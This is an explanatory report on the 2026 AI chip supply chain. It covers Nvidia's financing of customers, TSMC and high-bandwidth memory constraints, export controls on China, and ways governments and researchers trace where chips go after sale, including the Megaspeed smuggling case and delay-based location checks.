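Nvidia announced a much larger plan in August 2026 with the financial firms Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. Specially created companies would borrow money to buy chips, using the chips as security, and lease them to Nvidia's customers. If one customer failed, the company could lease the chips to another. Huang said Nvidia might support up to 25% of a project's cost, according to The National's *Nvidia turns to Wall Street giants to raise $500bn for AI infrastructure* (2026).

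The $500 billion is a target. Nvidia's quarterly results describe the money as coming "over time, subject to definitive agreements". The agreement with the six firms was only a few pages long and didn't commit any of them to raise money, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Wall Street Pledged to Mobilize $500 Billion for Nvidia*. By the second half of November they had put in no money, and some of the people involved expected no deal before 2027.

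Lenders want Nvidia to guarantee more than 25%, and they can cite the example of its competitor Broadcom, which develops custom AI chips with companies such as Google. Broadcom guaranteed about 85% of a $35 billion financing for Anthropic's chips and a little under three quarters of another $63 billion.

Nvidia's shareholders have pushed against this kind of financing. The Wall Street Journal reports that Nvidia's shares fell 5% the day after news of the possible $250 billion guarantee, and that Nvidia then reduced its commitment. Investors worry about circular financing, in which a supplier funds its own customers, making demand look stronger than it is. *硅谷AI大厂踩刹车，英伟达和白宫先慌了* (艾, 2026) reports that Huang replied in September that investing $1 and getting $100 back could hardly be called circular. But a good return so far doesn't answer the objection, because those sales may depend on customers'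 ability to keep raising money.

### The scare of November 2026

In November Nvidia's lenders and customers had to consider what would happen if the company reduced its financial support. Huang resigned on November 12, and Kress became interim chief executive. On November 17 she told investors that Nvidia was "rigorously evaluating future investments, commitments and guarantees". NPR's *Nvidia's board of directors brings Jensen Huang back as CEO* (2026) reports that the board reinstated Huang on November 23 after consulting senior US officials. President Trump had publicly called for his return.

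Neoclouds' borrowing costs rose sharply. CoreWeave had sold bonds in June that paid 9.625% a year. After the resignation, their price fell so far that a new buyer would earn nearly 15%, according to CNA's *Nvidia turmoil marks the end of easy money for the AI trade*. CoreWeave's payments on those bonds didn't change, but new lenders would probably also want about 15%. On $10 billion of new debt, that would add about $540 million a year in interest.

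The shares of CoreWeave and Nebius recovered somewhat after Kress said that Nvidia would keep supporting selected neoclouds. Later that week, the Nasdaq index fell 5.28% in a day after news that the US securities regulator was investigating Nvidia's accounting. Ha's *Global AI industry faces 'Nvidia taper tantrum'* cites an estimate by the UBS analyst Tim Arcuri that a retreat by Nvidia could quickly remove more than $50 billion of financing, and other estimates that put annual spending on AI infrastructure near $800 billion. A loss of $50 billion would be only about 6% of that spending, but it would severely hurt the companies that depend on this financing.

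Huang's departure can't explain all the damage, because credit was already tight. In October, three weeks before the resignation, Parekh noted yields above 15% on CoreWeave's bonds. Sales of new high-yield bonds by AI companies had also dried up by late September. The episode is better evidence of how fragile neocloud borrowing is than of how much Nvidia's support is worth.

The largest buyers hardly need that support. A portfolio manager told CNA that hyperscalers fund most of their AI spending from their own cash flow and ordinary borrowing. If a neocloud can't pay for its chips while demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell them to Microsoft or Google instead. In the week of Kress's warning, Nvidia raised its forecast of revenue growth for its next fiscal year from about 70% to 75%. Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley expected more of the $500 billion to go to established companies, mostly hyperscalers,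 but still thought neoclouds would provide close to a quarter of Nvidia's revenue.

The hyperscaler argument is convincing as long as chips remain scarce. Less financing from Nvidia would then concentrate chips among fewer companies without much reducing the number installed. If supply caught up with demand, hyperscalers might not want the chips that neoclouds could no longer afford, and total sales would fall.

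OpenAI and Anthropic fall between the two groups. They want far more computing power than they can finance themselves, so their landlords and lenders look for a guarantee from a richer company. Broadcom's deals with Anthropic show that the guarantor need not be Nvidia, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia* names Google as another company that uses its finances this way. Nvidia's existing contracts stayed in force throughout November, so a change of mind there would mainly affect datacenters that don't yet have financing.

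### TSMC's capacity

A chip designer has to reserve capacity before it knows exactly what it will sell. At TSMC that means reserving wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips, and places on the packaging lines. Nvidia's commitments for supplies and capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months. More than half of that total, $203 billion, falls in its fiscal year 2028, which begins in early 2027. The total is a poor guide to TSMC's share, because long-term memory purchases account for most of the latest increase.

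When TSMC's factories are full, capacity reserved by one chip designer leaves less for the others. TSMC therefore has to decide how to allocate its capacity before Nvidia decides how to allocate its chips. Packaging is a little easier to spread across suppliers. Nvidia has agreements with the specialist packagers SPIL and Amkor, and Kress said Nvidia might offer suppliers prepayments or other financial help to expand faster.

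A new chip factory typically takes two to three years to build and equip, and longer to reach full output, so a factory that TSMC approves now will add little supply before about 2029. Packaging lines generally take less time, but Huang said in September that he expected both packaging and high-bandwidth memory to stay in short supply until 2028.

TSMC has kept its capital spending near the top of a range of $52 billion to $56 billion while warning that capacity remains tight. Nvidia made more than that in profit, $65.3 billion, in the three months to October. TSMC has good reasons for spending less than its customers would like. If it builds too little, most of them will wait because they have few alternatives. If it builds too much and AI spending falls, it will have to pay for half-empty factories for years. Nvidia's long-term orders reduce that risk but don't remove it, since a collapse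 in demand would hurt Nvidia's ability to keep buying.

This caution probably slows the growth of computing power more than anything a chip company has done on purpose. Huang said Nvidia's earlier forecast of 70% growth reflected limited supply, and Nvidia raised it partly because it expected to secure more manufacturing capacity. TSMC could deliberately slow AI by postponing new factories, which would have little effect for the first two years, or by giving more of its existing production lines to other products, which would have an effect within months. It has little motive to do either, because AI chips fill its most advanced lines.

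### How far rival chips weaken Nvidia

Nvidia's profit margins don't show heavy pressure from Google's TPUs and other rival chips. Its gross margin rose from 73.4% to 74.8% in the year to October 2026. Nvidia now expects the margin to fall because of component costs, and plans to raise prices to recover some of them. When an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its market share against hyperscalers' own chips, CFO Colette Kress avoided the question.

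Rival chips have done more to reduce particular developers' dependence on Nvidia. Anthropic, which already uses Trainium chips and TPUs, signed contracts for $517 billion of computing power in 11 months, according to 艾, and expects to buy more than $300 billion of computing power from Amazon and Google over ten years. Some of that may run on Nvidia's chips, which both companies also rent out. But in November 2025 Anthropic agreed to start using Nvidia systems too, beginning with one gigawatt. While chips are scarce, a developer that can use several kinds will buy whatever it can get. A refusal by Nvidia would slow Anthropic's growth considerably but leave it with other large suppliers.

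OpenAI would find a refusal harder to cope with. It plans to have 30 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030, and Nvidia could supply 16 of them, including the whole Ohio campus. A neocloud that relies on Nvidia for its chips, part of its equity and the promises that back its loans would be in an even weaker position.

Rivals offer much less protection against a general shortage. To replace everything Nvidia shipped in late 2025, Google, Amazon and AMD would have had to roughly triple their combined output. They and Broadcom all rely on TSMC, so they could do that only with wafers and packaging that Nvidia had given up. The nine months quoted for restarting the H20, which Nvidia had already designed and sold, suggest that even a well-organised switch would take most of a year. TSMC could eventually make other companies' chips on the same lines if Nvidia stopped selling. A halt at TSMC itself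 would be harder to make up for, because these designers could replace at most a small part of the lost production for years.

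## Memory makers and the shortage of high-bandwidth memory

A chip designer that has secured enough of TSMC's capacity still can't finish an AI chip without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have already sold nearly all the HBM they can make in 2027, and Nvidia is testing chips that use less of it.

### From ordinary memory to HBM

HBM starts as DRAM, the working memory in every computer and phone. Factories print DRAM on silicon wafers and cut each wafer into small rectangles called dies. To make HBM, a manufacturer stacks eight or twelve dies on a base die, which handles communication with the processor, and connects the layers with through-silicon vias, tiny metal-filled holes through the silicon. ZDNet Korea's *중 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'* describes SK Hynix's method, which uses heat to fix each die loosely in place as the stack grows. A second heating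 completes the joints between all the layers, and workers then apply a liquid resin that hardens around them. The finished stacks go through testing and then to a packaging plant.

HBM is fast because it has many connections. A stack of HBM3E, the generation that brought in most HBM revenue in mid-2026, has 1,024 data lines that each carry up to 9.6 billion bits per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Together, the lines carry up to about 1.2 terabytes per second. The newest AI chips use HBM3E's successor, HBM4.

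Stacking also wastes silicon, because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each layer had a 97% chance of working, about 69% of twelve-layer stacks would work. At 90% per layer, only 28% would. HBM dies are also larger than ordinary DRAM dies. Together, these factors mean HBM needs more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and the ratio is rising, according to Manish Bhatia, Micron's chief operating officer (S&P Global, 2026).

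Nvidia's current Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of HBM, so one million chips need 288 million gigabytes. HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so the same wafers could have produced about 864 million gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 54 million laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

The ratio also affects which product a memory maker prefers to sell. Even ignoring the cost of stacking and testing, HBM must sell for more than three times as much per bit as ordinary memory to earn more from the same wafer. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3E sold for over four times the price of DDR5, the standard memory for servers, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025). If DDR5 prices had risen by about a third, the two would have earned about the same per wafer.

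DRAM contract prices rose by about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, according to IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026). Together, these rises amount to a 2.5-fold increase in six months. Herald Business reports that HBM, by contrast, was cheaper in the second quarter than a year earlier, because HBM3E prices had fallen and HBM4 was late.

Memory makers therefore have a bargaining advantage that Nvidia lacks. If AI chip designers won't pay enough for HBM, the memory makers can produce ordinary memory and still earn a great deal. Micron has since agreed to sharply higher HBM prices for 2027, which narrow the gap between its margins on HBM and on ordinary memory, according to 鲍 (2026), in *美光电话会*. But memory makers still depend on AI when they sell ordinary memory. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the policy institute CSIS, puts datacenters' share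 of world memory output in 2026 at roughly 70%.

### Profits, contracts and forecasts

SK Hynix made an operating profit of $62.1 billion on revenue of $78.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). Samsung's chip division, which includes its foundry, made about $80 billion. Micron's gross margin reached 87% in the quarter ending September 3, according to *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (Asianet Newsable, 2026). Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8%.

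The three companies now sell much of their output under contracts that typically last about five years. SK Hynix's contracts let prices follow the market within an agreed range and require deposits to ensure customers go through with their purchases, according to 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*. Some of Samsung's contracts set a minimum price, and the parties can add a year at each annual review, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung, SK hynix expand binding memory supply deals amid prolonged shortage*. Micron's are take-or-pay, so customers pay for the supply they reserve whether or not they use it. They have committed $32 billion in advance, mostly as cash deposits. The Business Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026) gives the two Korean companies' forecasts.

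| Company | Long-term agreements | HBM already sold | Expected length of shortage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 14 customers, over half of capacity for 2027 and 2028 | Through 2029 | To 2030 | 권, The Business Times |
| Samsung | 10 customers and 10 more in talks, aiming for 60–70% of capacity | All of 2027 | Through 2028 | The Business Times |
| Micron | 26 agreements, with over 75% of 2027 output committed | Most of 2027 | No end in sight | 鲍 |

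SK Hynix says it has sold out through 2029, but long-term agreements cover only a little over half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. The two are hard to reconcile, and some of the remaining demand presumably consists of looser promises that customers could more easily withdraw.

These forecasts come from companies that benefit when customers fear a long shortage and sign contracts early. Investors seem less convinced, since SK Hynix's shares in late October were about half their mid-year peak. In March, Hwang (2026) disputed the 2030 date in *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27* and expected increased production from new factories to make 2028 the turning point. Micron reports that demand has strengthened since then. A shortage through 2027 looks very likely because new factories can't add enough supply by then. The 2030 forecast is much more speculative because it depends on AI spending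 several years from now.

### Why memory makers build cautiously

CSIS estimates that a new memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and usually takes several years to start operating. Dan Kim of TechInsights told a seminar at South Korea's parliament in September that expansion takes three years or more. Micron expects the first wafers from its current expansion in mid-2027, and Bhatia told Reuters that new factories need a few more quarters after that to affect the market (The Standard, *Micron's AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells*). Micron is also increasing its construction budget, but most of the extra money won't provide clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, until late 2028.

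Memory makers also remember the last glut, in early 2023, when, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®*, the industry had 31 weeks of unsold memory. Much of a memory factory's cost is the same whether it runs or stands idle, so companies tend to keep producing as prices fall, which makes a glut worse. SK Hynix told investors in July that it would buy equipment in phases as customers confirmed their demand, according to The Korea Herald's *SK hynix rejects peak fears after record quarter*.

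The research firm IDC (2026) attributes part of the shortage to "deliberate supply discipline", meaning that the large producers favour profit over volume. SK Hynix does plan to return about 100 trillion won ($75 billion) to shareholders, compared with at least 40 trillion won of spending on capacity this year, though much of the payout comes from one-off investment gains. But Samsung is raising its chip spending by 62% in 2026, to 76.8 trillion won, which is hard to reconcile with holding back supply. The long-term contracts also encourage building, because deposits and minimum prices move some of the risk of another glut to the buyers.

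### How far memory limits the number of AI chips

Nvidia's plans for Rubin Ultra, a chip due in 2027, show how a memory shortage changes what a designer can make. Nvidia announced the chip with 1 terabyte of HBM. It has since tested versions with 256 and 192 gigabytes, according to *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* (Tom's Hardware). The HBM that now goes into one million Rubin chips would be enough for 1.5 million Rubin Ultras with 192 gigabytes each.

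KP calculates in *黃仁勳藉一場大缺貨改寫比賽規則 記憶體廠紅利沒預期那麼高了* that cutting memory per chip from the original 1 terabyte to 192 gigabytes would let Nvidia make about five times as many chips from the same memory. The gain in computing power would be smaller if Nvidia has also gone from four processor dies per chip to two, as press reports suggested in June. Memory per die would then fall from 256 gigabytes to 96, so the same memory would support about 2.7 times as many dies.

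Nvidia could also use eight-layer stacks instead of twelve-layer ones. TrendForce calculates that this would reduce each chip's memory by a third and allow up to 50% more chips. Each bit would cost 10% to 20% more in 2027, because fewer layers would share the cost of the base die.

Chips with less memory are worse at some jobs. Reading a question mostly requires fast calculation, but writing a long answer also requires keeping a large amount of temporary data about the conversation in memory. Nvidia can partly compensate by linking hundreds of chips so that they share their memory, and by moving some data to cheaper kinds of memory. So although memory makers set the total supply of HBM, chip designers have considerable freedom in how many processors they spread it across.

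Memory makers can also choose their buyers. According to *SK Hynix and Nvidia strike long-term deal to co-develop next-generation HBM* (Chen, 2026), SK Hynix's parent group and Nvidia signed letters of intent in July for a partnership worth over $500 billion, which includes long-term memory supply. A smaller chip designer without such an agreement may struggle to find HBM for 2027 at any price. But memory makers can't easily cut off a customer whose deposits they have taken.

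Memory makers lose their influence over an individual chip once they have sold the memory for it. Like a foundry, SK Hynix knows whose chips it supplies but has little way of knowing who will run them. The memory stack stores data for the processor beside it, and SK Hynix cannot use it to switch the chip off.

### Export controls and CXMT

Governments can block memory makers' sales even when the companies would rather sell. The United States restricted HBM exports to China on December 2, 2024. The restriction also covers SK Hynix and Samsung, because US export rules can apply to foreign chips made with American technology. Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% in September 2026, partly because the restrictions and the shortage had raised their HBM costs, according to CNews' *Дерзкий новичок из Китая взялся за выпуск передовой памяти для ИИ-ускорителей*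 (2026).

China's best hope of replacing foreign HBM is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. It has sent samples of HBM3E to Chinese chip designers and planned limited production by the end of 2026. About 20% to 30% of its output meets the specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. At a 25% yield, CXMT would need to start 2.8 times as many stacks as SK Hynix to get the same number of good ones. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. People familiar with CXMT put it three to five years behind the leaders, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*.

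Earlier reports of Chinese progress were too optimistic. In 2024, Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* relayed a claim that CXMT had begun mass-producing HBM2, a much older generation. CXMT then missed its target of mass-producing HBM3 in the first half of 2026. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* still found no Chinese manufacturer able to make HBM in volume. Huawei sells an AI chip with 112 gigabytes of HBM of its own design, but doesn't say who makes the memory.

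CXMT can now afford a long period of poor results in HBM. High prices for ordinary memory brought it a net profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier. Its planned factories could double its capacity to more than 600,000 wafers a month, close to Samsung's current level. TechInsights expects most of the new capacity to go to ordinary memory for now.

Even that could affect the supply of HBM elsewhere. Herald Business reports that Apple has been lobbying the US government for permission to use CXMT's memory. If more foreign companies bought ordinary memory from CXMT, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron could use more of their wafers for HBM. That would ease Nvidia's shortage, but the US government would also be helping to finance a Chinese competitor.

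South Korea has a strong interest in keeping HBM sales high and would lose much from a limit on sales to American customers. Samsung and SK Hynix together had about 83% of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, and Kim expected the United States to account for 97% of demand for the year. The two companies plan to invest 800 trillion won, roughly $600 billion, in four memory factories in the country's southwest. The government has promised to help with electricity and water and to prepare the site within five years. Samsung and SK Hynix also run some of their largest factories in China, which exposes them to pressure from Beijing.

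### Memory compared with processor design

Bhatia told Reuters that memory was "the chief constraint in AI", ahead of processors and electricity. He has an interest in saying so because he sells memory, but his claim is partly supported by Nvidia's testing of a new flagship chip with less memory than its current one. A company with Nvidia's buying power would have little reason to do that if it could get all the HBM it wanted. KP estimates that memory makes up 25% to 30% of the cost of a Vera Rubin server rack.

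The argument that memory is the tighter control point is strongest for the industry as a whole. If Nvidia refuses to supply a developer, the developer can use Google's or Amazon's chips, but those chips need HBM from the same three companies. More memory alone might not produce many more chips, though, because TSMC's advanced packaging is also scarce.

No single memory maker has as much power as the three together. All three supply HBM4 for Nvidia's newest chips, and Samsung more than doubled its share of the HBM market in a year, so customers can switch suppliers when there is spare capacity. If SK Hynix stopped selling HBM, the world would lose about half its supply, but chip designers could limit the drop in chip output to about a quarter by putting a third less memory in each chip. Nvidia accounts for about two thirds of AI computing power shipped and decides which customers get its chips.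 SK Hynix can influence that choice only through the designers it supplies.

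## Finding out where chips are after they are sold

Nvidia decides which customers get its chips, but it has much less control over where the chips go next. Any control after the sale depends on knowing where they are. An export ban does little if chips reach the banned country through another country, and a government can't check how a datacenter uses its chips if it doesn't know the datacenter exists.

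In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, is responsible for finding out where chips are after they are sold. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as saying that BIS has no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after the initial export.

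Estimates of how many chips are smuggled therefore differ widely. *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, which relays an October 2025 New York Times investigation, cites experts who think smugglers may have taken hundreds of thousands of restricted chips into China. Nvidia said a year later that the diversion found in recent court cases was "less than one half of one percent", according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Court cases cover only the chips that investigators have traced, so Nvidia's figure is at best a minimum.

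### Sales records and registries

An AI chip can change hands several times before it is used. Customers buy from Nvidia, from server builders such as Dell, or from small resellers, which get their stock from a few large distributors. Each sale produces an invoice, and each shipment produces a bill of lading, the carrier's document listing the goods and the parties. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how an auditor could use this paperwork. The auditor would pick a random sample of chips, compare the buyers, quantities and destinations with the export licence, and then check that the carrier's and warehouse's records agree.

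These checks can show that an American company sold chips to an authorised customer. They show much less about what the customer then did with the chips, because people can forge documents or hide behind shell companies, and auditors would need foreign governments' help to follow chips through resellers abroad. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low.

Sellers also have limited legal reason to look further. Nvidia and the server builders aren't liable for what happens after a resale unless they know the buyer means to divert the chips. But they may not deliberately avoid finding out, and they must ask questions when they see a warning sign, such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business.

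Outsiders can also trace chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit research group, used trade and ownership records to examine how restricted Nvidia chips reach China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the group identified $13.4 million worth of chips moving through regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. It also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to one Singapore company, Megaspeed. American prosecutors have charged 17 people over smuggling that they value in the billions of dollars, so the trade records probably miss most of the traffic, though they seem more useful for identifying buyers.

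Sales records also go out of date. BIS knows from licence applications and export filings what companies have shipped, but not what a particular building contains today, though it requires some approved foreign datacenters to keep inventories and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a central registry that would list every controlled chip's serial number and owner. Investigators could then notice if two companies reported the same chip, or if a chip's owner and declared location didn't match other records.

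A registry lists only what owners have declared. To test it, BIS could pick serial numbers at random and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. An owner that had shipped its chips to another country would struggle to get them back in time.

A fairly small sample would catch a large diversion. If a tenth of a customer's chips are missing, 29 random requests have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1% are missing, it takes 299 requests to have the same chance. Answering these requests wouldn't greatly disrupt a large datacenter. Operators at one American supercomputing center had to replace about 0.45% of their AI chips each year because of faults. At that rate, a datacenter with 10,000 chips would replace 45 a year.

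Embassies would have more to adjust to, because they would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a chip with a false serial number. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest starting in a few high-risk countries, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. No government uses random returns for export controls yet, so Avellar and Grunewald's rating of "high" effectiveness is a judgement about a proposed design.

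### Inspections

Inspectors can visit the sites where chips are supposed to be. Before a visit, the company gives them the export licence, a list of serial numbers and a plan of the server racks. The inspectors then check a random sample of machines against the list. Without the list, they wouldn't know how many chips should be there and could notice only a very large shortfall.

Avellar and Grunewald consider on-site inspection highly effective but too expensive for routine use. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and the two think even the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for 2027 wouldn't fully fix these problems. They would reserve inspections for high-risk exports and let BIS accredit private auditors to do some of the work.

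Inspectors can also be fooled. In a 2026 indictment, prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server builder Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China, using non-working replica servers to deceive inspectors. An inspector could expose such a replica by switching it on, but not by reading its labels alone. The check would be stronger if the inspector also requested an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement of the chip's identity.

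Video inspections cost less than visits. An auditor can watch through fixed cameras or direct an employee carrying a camera through the building. The auditor can ask the employee to show a particular rack or hold up a code, and because these requests are unpredictable, it is harder to pass off a recording as live video. The requests are a weaker defence against software that can generate convincing video in real time. Avellar and Grunewald rate both kinds of video inspection below a visit.

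Any inspection shows only where chips are on that day, and covers only the places inspectors know about. Nuclear inspections in Iraq were built around visits to known facilities, and they failed to detect a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s.

### What Nvidia knew about Megaspeed

Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed are a good test of how much a seller can find out about a customer. Megaspeed began in 2023 as the Singapore offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud firm, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. It soon committed to buying about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, which it put in datacenters in Malaysia and Indonesia. Sellers are expected under export rules to question this sort of customer, a young company with Chinese origins and very large orders.

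A BIS official visited Megaspeed's Malaysian datacenter in September 2024. Some of the Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes, and American officials worried that someone could easily have sent it elsewhere after the visit. They also suspected that other chips had already gone to China, but they had no conclusive evidence. They then passed their concerns to the Singaporean and Malaysian authorities and to Nvidia.

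According to a joint statement from the Commerce and Justice Departments, reported in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*, investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. BIS agents and Singaporean officials later inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed its chief executive.

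Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described the company's own checks to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, at a hearing that followed reports of his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. He said Nvidia's chips usually arrive at a datacenter inside computers and often stay in their boxes for weeks or months. Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect its shipments, and Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed was hiding some of the boxes, according to Huang's testimony in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, then put Megaspeed on the no-sale list.

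That account is hard to reconcile with what Huang had said about Megaspeed only weeks earlier. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that Nvidia had "studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one". The two statements could both be true if Nvidia finished the count later, or counted only the chips that Megaspeed had installed. Either way, the count depended on what Megaspeed let Nvidia see.

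In her opening statement at the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up in a datacenter project in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang conceded that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China, and blamed a supply chain in which the culprit might be a customer's customer's customer. He said Nvidia was still investigating and hadn't found proof that Megaspeed was responsible. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

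Teter had testified to two House committees behind closed doors the day before. Lawmakers said Huang had portrayed Teter as responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them he wasn't. Nvidia had announced a new post of chief compliance officer on November 30, which suggests that it also saw a gap. In KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), Representative Brian Mast says Nvidia probably had the controls of a video-game chip company. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas about possible smuggling, though a person familiar with the matter said investigators don't regard the company as a target.

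Nvidia eventually stopped selling to Megaspeed, a customer worth billions of dollars, so seller checks have some value. But it did so about nine months after the BIS visit and within weeks of a government request for records. The public evidence doesn't show whether the blocked inspections alone would have led Nvidia to stop. Stopping sales also couldn't recover any chips Megaspeed had already received. In October 2025, four months after the sales stopped, Nvidia still said publicly that there was no evidence of chips being smuggled to China.

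The US government was even slower to act against Megaspeed itself. It opened its investigation in 2024 but didn't add Megaspeed, its Malaysian subsidiary and five other companies to a trade blacklist until November 23, 2026, according to *USA setzen Firma Megaspeed in Nvidia-Kontroverse auf schwarze Liste*. Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia had already ended Megaspeed's contract in April 2026 and given 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer.

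### Estimates from outside

Researchers can learn a lot about where chips are without access to internal company records. Epoch AI starts with chip sales and uses public documents to work out who owns the chips. To locate datacenters, it searches public sources for possible sites and confirms the details with building permits, company documents and satellite images.

Epoch AI has traced far more chips to their owners than to specific datacenters. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that, of about 20.2 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. The datacenters that Epoch AI had individually identified held only 15% of the total.

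Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so outsiders might be able to find more than the 15%. Smaller sites are harder to find, though. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably spot a datacenter that uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, because its cooling equipment looks different from that of other buildings. Smaller datacenters may look like ordinary warehouses or offices, and they also employ fewer people and leave fewer public records.

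Better algorithms make this limit more important, because the same training result takes fewer chips each year. Satellites could find the site that a large project needs now but might well miss the smaller site that the same project would need in three years.

Some outside evidence comes from the chips or from the models trained on them. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 4,724 Nvidia GPUs that were openly reporting their model names and identifiers from internet addresses registered in China. They included 32 B300s, which are among Nvidia's most advanced chips. Lava warned that the addresses don't prove where the chips are, because traffic from another country can pass through a Chinese address.

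The research group UnemploymentLabs looked instead at published Chinese models. Developers start training by filling a neural network with random numbers, and the software divides this work among a chip's processing units. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 of these units, while Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, and the division leaves a statistical pattern that survives in the finished model. The researchers reproduced the pattern and concluded that DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3.1 and two other models had started out on Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using*. The match disappeared when they changed the number of units in their reconstruction, which is good evidence that they identified the right kind of chip. The developers could have rented the chips abroad, so the match doesn't show where the chips were. The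 method also works only on models whose internal numbers the developer has published.

Insiders may have information that neither method can provide. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill then went to the House.

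### Location from the delay of a signal

A chip can help to prove its own location if it is running and connected to a network. Satellite navigation is a poor way to do this, because the signals are too weak to get through a datacenter's walls and are easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, instead proposed measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message. The check has four steps:

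1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge containing a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip's registered identity.
4. It converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

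The random number prevents anyone from preparing a reply in advance. The signature stops another computer nearby from answering for the chip, as long as nobody has copied the key.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance:

greatest distance in kilometres = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

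If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark, but it may be much closer. Cables rarely run in straight lines, network equipment delays traffic, and the chip needs time to sign. All of these lengthen the round trip, and the landmark measures only the total time, not how much of it was due to distance. A chip in the next building with a slow connection can give the same result as one 1,000 kilometres away. The calculation therefore gives a circle that contains the chip, but not the chip's position within it.

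An upper limit on a chip's distance from a landmark is often enough for export controls. Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, which is about 1,900 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. If a landmark in the city got a reply within 15 milliseconds, the chip would be no more than 1,500 kilometres away and couldn't be on Hainan or the Chinese mainland. Ruling out China is harder for a chip in Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border. The reply would have to reach a landmark there in under two milliseconds, including the time the chip took to sign it.

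Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must be inside every circle. If the same chip answered a server in Singapore within 8 milliseconds and one in Bangkok within 14, it would be within 800 kilometres of Singapore and 1,400 of Bangkok. The overlap includes most of Peninsular Malaysia and parts of Thailand and Sumatra, but not Borneo. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this approach's precision relatively low, and even a good result would identify a region rather than a building.

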